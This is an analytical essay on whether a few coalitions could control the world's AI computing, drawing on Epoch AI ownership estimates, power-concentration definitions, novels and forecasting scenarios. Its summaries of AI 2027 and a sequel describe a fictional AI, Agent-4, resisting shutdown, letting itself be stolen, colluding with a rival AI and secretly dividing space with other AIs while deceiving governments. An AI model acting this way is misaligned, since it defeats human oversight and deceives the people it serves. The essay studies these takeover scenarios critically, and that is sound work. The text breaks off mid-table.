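# Control of the world's computing by a few actors: the scenario and the evidence

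## What does it mean for a few actors to control the world's computing?

Compute is the number of calculations a set of machines can carry out in a given time. Companies that develop artificial intelligence need enormous amounts of it, and most of the machines that supply it are in large, expensive buildings whose owners can decide who gets access. These facts are the basis for one scenario of the future, in which a few coalitions of companies, states or both come to control nearly all the world's computing, giving them power over everyone else. A coalition here is a group that decides together how its computing is used, so companies that merely buy from the same chip maker do not form one.

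The premise bundles four claims:

1. A few coalitions hold nearly all the world's computing.
2. Outsiders cannot replace that computing soon.
3. The coalitions can actually direct how it is used.
4. Directing it gives them power over people outside the coalitions.

Each claim needs its own evidence. We can find out who holds the machines by counting them. Whether outsiders could replace them depends on construction times and the supply of chips. Whether the holders can direct their use depends on contracts, laws and who is able to shut the machines down. Whether any of this gives the holders power over people is a political question. Some of the claims could also be true while others are false. A group of companies might own almost every chip but have leased them all to others for fifteen years. In that case they would hold the machines but not direct their use. Or the coalitions might run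 their machines as they please while governments, armies and courts elsewhere carry on without them.

"Nearly all the world's computing" is also too broad, because it includes phones, laptops and office servers, which have billions of owners. The claim worth testing is about the specialised machines that AI requires.

### The machines and what they do

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google designs its own kind, the TPU. Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a model, also called inference, means using the trained parameters to answer a request.

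In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) took a census of where the largest cloud providers offer GPUs. They found a "Compute North" of countries whose machines suit training, a "Compute South" whose machines suit running models, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute. A Compute South country could host an AI service within its borders and still rely on foreign developers for the model. Open-weight models reduce that reliance because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

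*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasizes that chips are physical, so people can be denied access to them, whereas access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict. Large AI projects are also easy to detect, since they often need thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place, and computing power is easy to measure. The paper presents these properties as reasons for governing AI through compute, because they allow an authority to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. A coalition with worse intentions could exploit the same properties.

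Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing in its own data centres. Computing infrastructure is a wider term that covers the chips, data centres, networks, power supply and cloud software used to deliver computing to users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a region short of grid capacity, water or connections faces barriers to deploying AI, however good its software is.

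Researchers measure compute in operations per second or as an equivalent number of reference chips, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record of a data-centre campus in Texas, gives both. With all eight buildings running, which Epoch AI dates to November 2026, the campus provides about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second, and its computing equipment draws 824 megawatts. A simple count of chips would be misleading because newer chips perform many more operations per second. The first building, for example, has room for about 50,000 recent Nvidia chips, a capacity Epoch AI counts as 127,000 H100s.

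The Abilene record also suggests what "soon" could mean in the claim that outsiders cannot soon replace the coalitions' computing. Land clearing began in May 2024. The first building was running sixteen months later, and the last two come about twenty-nine months after the start. But the builders had a chip supplier, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion. Outsiders would first have to get past the chokepoints, the essential stages of supply that few actors control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names chip design, fabrication and EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. So replacement on this scale takes two or three years for a rich buyer whom the suppliers will serve, and longer, by an unknown amount, for one they refuse. Outsiders might not need to match all of the coalitions' computing, though, because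 having enough to keep their own banks, hospitals and ministries running would already change their position.

### Five kinds of control

Control, as distinct from ownership, is the practical ability to decide who may use a computing resource, for what, and whether it runs at all. Different actors can hold different parts of that ability. At Abilene there are five of them, going by Epoch AI's record and by a report on the site's financing in The Decoder, a technology news outlet:

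| Kind of control | What its holder can decide | Holder at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the machines | Who may rent them, and on what terms | Oracle, a software and cloud company |
| Hosting them on one's territory | Which laws and permits apply to the site | The United States, and Texas within it |
| Supplying their parts | Whether more and newer chips arrive | Nvidia |
| Renting them | What they compute from day to day | OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT |
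| Being able to switch them off | Whether they run at all | Crusoe, which operates the facility |

The last row is an inference from Crusoe's role. A company that runs a building's power and cooling can presumably stop the machines inside it. Oracle could presumably also lock OpenAI out of the chips, and a court or government agency might order either company to do so, so several parties may be able to cut off OpenAI's computing.

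The Abilene site also has financiers besides these five. Crusoe (2025) announced that it would sponsor six of the buildings jointly with funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl and with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Siegler, a technology commentator, also reports loans from the bank JPMorgan and a fifteen-year lease under which Oracle takes the site, pays for the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Lenders and landlords normally gain a say only when somebody stops paying. Even so, these arrangements show that the name on a building may reveal little about who funds or uses it, and Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI warns, in a passage that TechSpot quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre can leave its users unknown.

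It is unclear whether all these parties form one coalition or several, which is a difficulty for the premise. If Oracle, OpenAI, Nvidia, Crusoe and the American government act together, a single group holds every kind of control over a million H100s' worth of computing, but if they fall out, each can obstruct the others. Counting chips by owner does not show which of these is the case.

Control can also be split between states. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, where G42, an Emirati company with state backing, will likely own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports that the project is part of a deal President Trump brokered, although Washington had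 earlier limited exports of advanced technology to the Emirates because of their close ties to China. The United States could stop the campus from growing by changing its export policy, even though the campus is on Emirati soil.

Export policy acts mainly on chips that have not yet shipped. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that a government may also have influence over machines already in place if its own companies operate them. They collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, though they could identify no operator for 36% of the value. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so two governments may both claim authority over the same data centre. Whether a government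 can enforce that authority by compelling access to data or restricting the use of the chips depends, according to the paper, on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

Sovereign compute is computing that a state can keep running and govern without another state's permission, and a data centre on home soil may fall well short of that. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can have a lot of compute on its territory while foreign companies own the data centres and supply the chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier empirical studies that judging by location or policy can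 overestimate actual control.

A physical attack can disrupt computing under any of these arrangements. Soon after war broke out in the Gulf, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Such an attacker can stop the machines without being able to use them, so a coalition that holds every contract and permit may still not fully control whether its computers run.

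### Power, wealth and market share

Concentration of power means that a small group can impose decisions on others who cannot effectively resist or remove it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from the sociologist Max Weber's similar idea that power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They set a much higher bar for the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must entrench itself until it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Economic monopolies and repressive governments already concentrate power and do severe harm, but they do not automatically meet this definition.

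In their framework, uneven access to hardware or AI models is one way of acquiring power. Uneven access to hardware satisfies only part of the definition. A coalition could hold most of the world's accelerators without ever disempowering a majority, or it could disempower a majority for five years and then lose power.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines its subject as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Even seizing a powerful government would not meet that definition, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the article, uses the phrase "unchecked power over everyone else". A coalition that used its computing to dictate policy to a dozen small countries would have concentrated power in the ordinary sense,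 but it would not meet either of these stricter definitions.

Great inequality of wealth can coexist with a fairly wide spread of political power. Hadshar notes that the three richest men in the world together own more than $1 trillion, yet over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Hadshar allows that this might stay true even if a few people or organisations held most of the ability to earn money and get things done, as long as laws and institutions still constrained them. The worry is that these institutions might fail to do so, because they evolved in a world that runs on human labour, with capabilities spread much more evenly.

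Market share is even weaker evidence of control. Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, by Stead and Hobbs's figure, but the buyer of a chip ordinarily decides what it computes. An invented scenario in Hadshar's article illustrates the difference between market share and power. Two American AI companies propose a merger that would control 60% of the compute used to train and run the country's AI systems, and the president wants to block it. A government council that depends on one company's AI warns of collapse, based on its economic models. Citizens' AI advisers argue for the merger, and the president's proposal fails. The 60% is a market share, while the power lies in overcoming an elected president's opposition to the merger.

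A coalition that controlled the machines could gain power over people outside it in two ways. The first is to refuse them computing. Stead and Hobbs suggest that an actor controlling infrastructure on which governments and industries depend could dictate terms to them. The second is to put the machines to work for itself. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* observes that AI systems can be copied indefinitely, so one person with enough computing infrastructure and a capable enough system could command an army of AI agents. Refusal works only on people who need the computing. An army of agents would also threaten people who don't, but it requires far more capable and obedient AI than refusal does.

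### A few coalitions and a single authority

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Stead and Hobbs use the term for a military lead in AI-enabled weapons and intelligence that would neutralise adversaries' deterrents and defences. Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive lead" in technology as one route to what he called a singleton.

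*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition does not depend on who decides or how well, so a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton could also contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does.

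If three coalitions each held a third of the world's AI compute, none would be a singleton or have a decisive strategic advantage, because each could still threaten the other two. Together, though, they might well have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Bostrom's idea of an "agency" is also broad enough to include a self-enforcing code that enough parties adopt and police. Three coalitions that bound themselves to common rules and could punish defectors might therefore form a singleton without merging.

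The difference matters most when things go wrong. Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that a divided world can't, such as arms races, but he also lists protections that a bad singleton would remove. A badly run state can lose ground to competitors, lose people to emigration, or be invaded, and better-run societies nearby give its reformers an example to cite. All of these protections require places that the bad state doesn't control. How much protection would remain under a handful of coalitions depends on whether a country or person shut out by one could turn to another.

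## How have stories and written scenarios pictured this world?

Novelists have imagined rule by computer since at least the 1960s. More recently, forecasters have written scenarios, which are accounts of an imagined future that give causes, dates and sometimes percentages. The scenarios are the better test of the premise because readers can check these details for plausibility. The novels show which parts of the premise people found easy to imagine.

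### Novels

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America hands its nuclear arsenal to a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. The president makes the handover irreversible because he expects an unemotional machine to keep the peace better than people do. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two computers demand a link to each other. When their governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to stop the incoming missile until the link is restored. The governments give in. The computers then aim both arsenals at the rest of the world, and Colossus announces that it is in charge.

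Colossus doesn't need a large share of the world's computing to do any of this. Its power comes from the missiles, which a government chose to give it. The two rivals also join forces almost as soon as they can communicate, so nobody can turn to one for protection from the other.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), people trade computing on a world market. Some characters are software copies of humans, who exist only while somebody pays for the machines that run them, and rich copies can afford to think faster than poor ones. Nobody uses the machines to rule, but people without money are still shut out of them. In Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006), people own their devices, but the government controls the hardware inside them. Ownership and control are also split in real data centres.

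The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* claims that science fiction could not imagine a few profit-seeking corporations controlling nearly all AI. It cites HAL 9000, the computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which in the story comes from a University of Illinois laboratory. The film's makers apparently assumed that AI research would stay in universities, with some military involvement. *Colossus* also fits the claim, since states build and own both of its computers.

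But the claim is too broad to hold for science fiction in general. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a family-run corporation owns two powerful AIs. In Egan's short story "Crystal Nights" (2008), a technology billionaire uses his own hardware to try to evolve artificial minds. None of these stories is really about the landlord of the article's title, a handful of companies that rent computing to everyone else, including their would-be competitors. That arrangement is much more prominent in the forecasters' scenarios.

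### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they race to build AI that is better than people at nearly everything. The group says it aimed for predictive accuracy and that the story is neither a recommendation nor the only possible future.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies the scenario, projects that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. By then, Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each own 18% of it, and China's four largest technology companies would together own 8%.

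Dean also projects who will use the machines, assuming that OpenAI stays in the lead. Several rows in the table count only work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

| User | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google, AGI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China, AGI work | 2–3% | 12% |
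| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta, AGI work | 4% | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

Dean calls these projections informed but uncertain. They also don't quite agree, with xAI owning 9% of the world's AI compute in one and using 12% in the other, even though Dean derives the second figure from the first. The projected direction has some support so far. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, but cautions that the data are too thin to establish a stable trend.

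Commercial growth therefore takes the leading company to about a fifth of the world's AI compute, and in the story politics then raises its share to half. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The White House, also worried about so much power in one private firm, sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials to manage OpenBrain jointly.

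The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51*, people become obsolete in AI development and eventually lose control. In the second, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and its lead over DeepCent shrinks. To protect that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain.

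OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, according to the AI Futures Project, but the part OpenBrain doesn't have is in small clusters, runs critical services or would take too long to secure. Although China has meanwhile moved most of its AI compute into a single national project, OpenBrain still has five times as much as DeepCent.

The committee grows to between ten and twenty people, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. All members must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. Each can also read every other member's conversations with the AIs, so that nobody can use superhuman help to plot against the rest. Some members still fantasise about taking over the world, but several of them hold back because they fear that their allies or the AIs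 would betray them.

These safeguards protect the committee's members from each other, but people outside it have much less to rely on. The AI Futures Project likens the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation that can shape all later ones as it pleases. The forecasters expect the public to eventually work out how much power the committee has, since cheap AI would help people investigate it, but they say the committee could prevent this by keeping honest AIs away from the public.

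Half of the world's AI compute is enough for all this, well short of the "nearly all" in the premise. It is enough because the other half is scattered, already in use or held by a weaker rival, and because OpenBrain's AIs are by then doing the research that would once have let a clever competitor catch up with fewer chips.

### Three American companies and one Chinese

*AI 2027* depicts one dominant American company. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the group's war games usually feature one leader and a few close followers, because he expects large data centres to bring strong returns to scale. He is not at all confident that states will have more control than corporations.

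The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes the American race closer and has Agent-4 fight back when its makers turn on it. The events still take place in 2027 to keep the two stories comparable, although that year is not the group's median forecast for superhuman AI. They unfold as follows:

1. In early 2027 OpenBrain leads two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, by one month. DeepCent is more than six months behind, and Chinese hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models to close the gap.
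2. By September Agent-4 has developed aims of its own. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy joins forces with DeepCent's AI.
3. In October a leaked memo exposes the danger. Elaris and NeuroMorph, which were already discussing a merger, combine under the Elaris name. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new company, which adopts Elaris's model, Elara-3.
4. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. China then takes the lead, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.
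5. Agent-4 publishes its own trained parameters and offers itself to the leaders of several dozen countries as protection against American domination. The United States responds by offering 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American auditors inspect their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse the terms and start using Agent-4.
6. In December Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the Emirates, where Iranian drones have also hit Amazon's real ones. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues.
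7. The AIs negotiate a settlement. DeepCent's AI will get 50% of outer space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage the last 25% for the United States and its allies.

The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the settlement. They present it to most governments as the enforcer of an arms-control treaty, and only the highest levels of the American government know about the division of space. Governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute for the first few months of 2028. From the spring, data centres gradually come back online, while factories start to produce chips that can run only Consensus-1. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

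People on Earth then prosper materially, with a universal basic income and fusion power. But Elara-3 helps overthrow the governments of China and other authoritarian countries, and an American-led world government takes over. Humanity has also lost three-quarters of space in a bargain that almost nobody knew about. In Bostrom's terms, the three AIs have created a singleton without merging.

The scenario gives no percentages for the companies' compute. The law that makes OpenBrain a buyer in *AI 2027* makes it a seller here, so the company's large stock of machines gives it no protection once the President prefers a competitor. Countries that refuse American compute can turn to another coalition, but it deceives them.

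### Companies that governments can't do without

Both of those stories depend on superhuman AI. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, one of which needs only much weaker systems. They arrange the scenarios by how fast AI improves and how many actors develop the most advanced systems, though they call the positions approximate.

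The scenario closest to the premise is "Big AI". In it, access to computing decides who can build good AI, and America's grip on the chip supply chain favours American firms. The cost of training keeps newcomers out, and worries about misuse lead to limits on advanced open-weight models. By mid-2027 three American companies have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI systems. The scenario doesn't give their share of the computing.

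In one of its two endings, "Silicon Blackmail", the European Union tries to limit how AI companies use data for training. The three companies jointly warn that they may degrade their service in Europe or leave, and the EU weakens its rules after months of negotiation. When several American states propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending, the companies threaten to stop operating there too. Elections and civil liberties survive, but by 2029 politicians consider what the companies will tolerate when they write laws.

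"The Plateau" is at the other end of the axis. In this scenario, adding computing power no longer makes AI much better, and small, cheap models run on phones and laptops. In the happier of its two endings, AI becomes an ordinary tool that most people can afford. In the other, people strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model and use it for large-scale hacking. Governments then ban the publication of large models, and small businesses again depend on a few suppliers, paying the makers of closed AI to defend them.

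The "Diplomacy" scenario starts with an international safety effort. In one of its endings, a global licensing system makes AI safe and widely beneficial but lets a few licensed firms corner the market. The other two scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

Bratton, Chen and Likavčan imagine large regions controlling computing in their introduction to *Hemispherical Stacks*, a collection of scenarios from the research programme Antikythera. A "stack" is everything a computing system depends on, from minerals and energy to cloud platforms and the screens people use. They argue that the world is dividing into sovereign stacks, and they already see American, Chinese, Indian and Gulf ones, with a European one perhaps to come. Cloud platforms have taken on jobs that states used to do, such as establishing people's identity, making maps and issuing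 currency, while states are turning into cloud platforms.

Bratton and colleagues don't estimate what share of the world's computing each stack would hold. An ordinary person would presumably depend on whichever stack covered their region, and in their introduction, Bratton and colleagues leave open whether that would be good or bad. They prefer scenarios that are neither utopian nor dystopian. They call the genre "scenario fiction" and distinguish it from science fiction by its focus on institutions and supply chains instead of a hero. They also fault traditional think tanks for writing scenarios that protect existing institutions.

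### What a scenario can and can't show

Writing out a scenario step by step forces an author to check whether the steps fit together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes two earlier attempts at an ending, first one without Consensus-1 and then one in which it served many nations. Both ran into problems, which suggests that AIs that distrust each other would need some enforcer to make a deal last. The scenario acknowledges, however, that the difficulty might only reflect its author's lack of imagination.

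A story whose steps fit together can still be very unlikely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. The outcome could be more likely, since other sequences might lead to it. Authors also choose between branches for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The AI Futures Project scenario could equally have ended with the deal collapsing into a world war, but its author chose the version in which the deal holds, largely because that version was easier to model.

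Agreement between scenarios is weak evidence too, because scenarios reuse each other's material. The 2026 story takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a later scenario about Europe's place in AI, bases its estimates heavily on Dean's.

The most important gaps concern how control passes from one actor to another. *AI 2027* depends on rival executives giving up their computing for token payments and not going to court. The AI Futures Project concedes that their resistance would make the plan a political and legal nightmare, and suggests that the government might win them over by offering them a place in the project. It explains in one footnote that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Both of its stories also assume that whoever buys the machines will be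 able to direct them, even though AIs are by then running much of the companies' security and research.

"Silicon Blackmail" depends on three competitors making the same threat, and Özcan and colleagues don't explain why none of them drops the threat to win Europe's business. It also depends on Europe having no alternative, although in the scenario Europe has built AI data centres to match America's largest and its own AI is only twelve to eighteen months behind. Nobody in the story asks whether Europe could manage with its own AI.

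## How concentrated is computing today?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and most of it is in the United States, but no single company or country holds nearly all of it. Some stages of the supply chain before the data centre are far more concentrated, and one has a single supplier.

### Making the chips

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI business into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. It looks at which layers the world's twenty largest AI companies work in. The seven most valuable are all American, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other thirteen. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta work in most or all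 of the layers, as do Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. A company counts as present in a layer even if it builds only for its own use, so this measures breadth. The bulletin gives the companies' market values but not their shares of any layer.

Computing is most concentrated at the stages that specialist companies handle. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make chips for competing designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that an Oxford study of cloud data centres found that most of their chips were Nvidia's and that the vast majority came from Taiwan. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts Taiwan's global market share at 70%, citing the insurer Allianz Trade. That figure fits contract manufacturing (making chips that other companies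 have designed), not semiconductor sales as a whole, and it isn't specific to AI chips, where Taiwan's share is probably higher.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, this memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, partly because each new generation of chips carries more of it.

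Nvidia leads in designing accelerators, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Stead and Hobbs's figure of 83% was Nvidia's share of sales by value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up just over 60% of the world total by computing power, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest. The figures presumably differ partly because Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and don't pay Nvidia's prices for them.

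Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. American export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC's factories and limit its access to foreign memory chips.

### Who owns the accelerators

The largest owners are the "hyperscalers", companies that run huge numbers of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. A press report reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the other four American hyperscalers, and the shares below are calculated from those figures.

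| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5 million | about 24% |

Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' combined share at 71% for the last quarter of 2025. None of these companies publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI has to infer the numbers:

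1. It starts with the revenue that chip vendors report and uses average prices, along with any direct disclosures, to estimate how many chips of each type they sold.
2. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of eight-bit operations each can perform. A recent Google chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.
3. It divides the chips among owners. It gives Google and Amazon the chips they designed themselves, and gives Huawei's to China. For Nvidia's chips it combines the company's own statements with outside analysts' estimates.
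4. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and a 90% interval.

The third step takes the most judgement. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one spends. Analysts attributed roughly 11% of that revenue to Meta in 2024. Epoch AI noticed that if the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending just as Meta was expanding quickly. It therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It had only one firm's estimate of Oracle's purchases in 2024, and it extrapolated from 2024 for AMD's customers in 2025.

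The estimates have wide intervals. For Google's own chips, the median estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The owners' shares may be somewhat more reliable than their totals, because an error in the estimate of Nvidia's overall sales would raise or lower most owners' totals together.

Some of the difficulties are not statistical. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customers, often server assemblers, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. The dataset also attributes ownership informally, so it doesn't show outside investors and lenders like those at Abilene. Peak operations per second is also a poor guide to a chip's performance when memory or communication between chips is the bottleneck.

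These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power vendors add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold rate, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold would always be less than a year old. An owner that stopped buying would lose 60% of its share within a year, which would take Google from 25% to 10%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to half of Google's entire stock of them at the end of 2025. Some may go to other buyers, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026, so it is no longer safe to count every chip Google designs as Google's.

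### Who uses them

The companies with the best-known AI models own little of the hardware behind them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
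| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or about 30% of the world's AI compute. So at the end of 2025, most AI accelerators were used for something other than training and running these five developers' models. Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose which advertisements and posts people see, and the cloud providers rent accelerators to thousands of other customers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about a third of the computing that Google owned.

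OpenAI owned almost no compute but may have used more than any other developer. It rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A developer can also rent from a direct competitor. In Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centres, SpaceXAI is listed as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

Companies that own computing hardware often have a financial stake in the businesses that depend on it. Frost and colleagues found that large American AI companies took part in nearly 70% of investment deals in the market for AI models between 2020 and 2024, compared with about 15% of deals in computing hardware.

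### The division by country

The most familiar national shares, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI systems from public sources and added up the performance in each country. A system qualified if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.

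The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Google's chips are underrepresented because the company rarely publicises where it installs them. Chinese systems are also hard to find, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues still believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

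Later reports with similar figures don't necessarily add evidence. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but it cites Epoch AI, which maintains the Pilz dataset. It puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. It also says that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

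Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, using customs records and figures for China's own production. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. World Trade Atlas, a website built on trade statistics, warns that the international product codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, so any estimate based on customs data needs assumptions about what was in the shipments. Even so, a figure of about three-quarters for the American share is fairly credible, because the two methods nearly agree on it and are likely to go wrong in different ways.

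China's share is less certain. The estimate of just over 5% in the table of owners leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies bought openly would bring their share to 8 or 9% of the world's total, close to the customs estimate. None of these figures includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American export controls generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers may therefore use more compute than China contains.

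Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the Pilz dataset in 2025, and the public sector owned less than 20%. A country can therefore have a large share of computing power without its government owning the machines.

### Nine companies and 70%

The news outlet GZERO Media reports that nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs, and attributes the figure to Oxford University. Its hub counts match those in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. According to The Decoder, these researchers mapped where AI computing was available by checking the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers. Nine is therefore the number of companies they chose to study, rather than a result of their research.

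In the study, American companies run 87 hubs, Chinese companies run 39 and European companies run 6. All 132 appear to belong to the nine providers, so the 70% figure can't be those providers' share of the hubs studied. It is most likely their share of the wider cloud market, which would explain why the researchers chose them.

The study's more useful result is the difference between where hubs are and who runs them. Futurism's *Artificial Inequality* gives the count by location.

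| | Hubs on its territory | Hubs its companies run |
|---|---|---|
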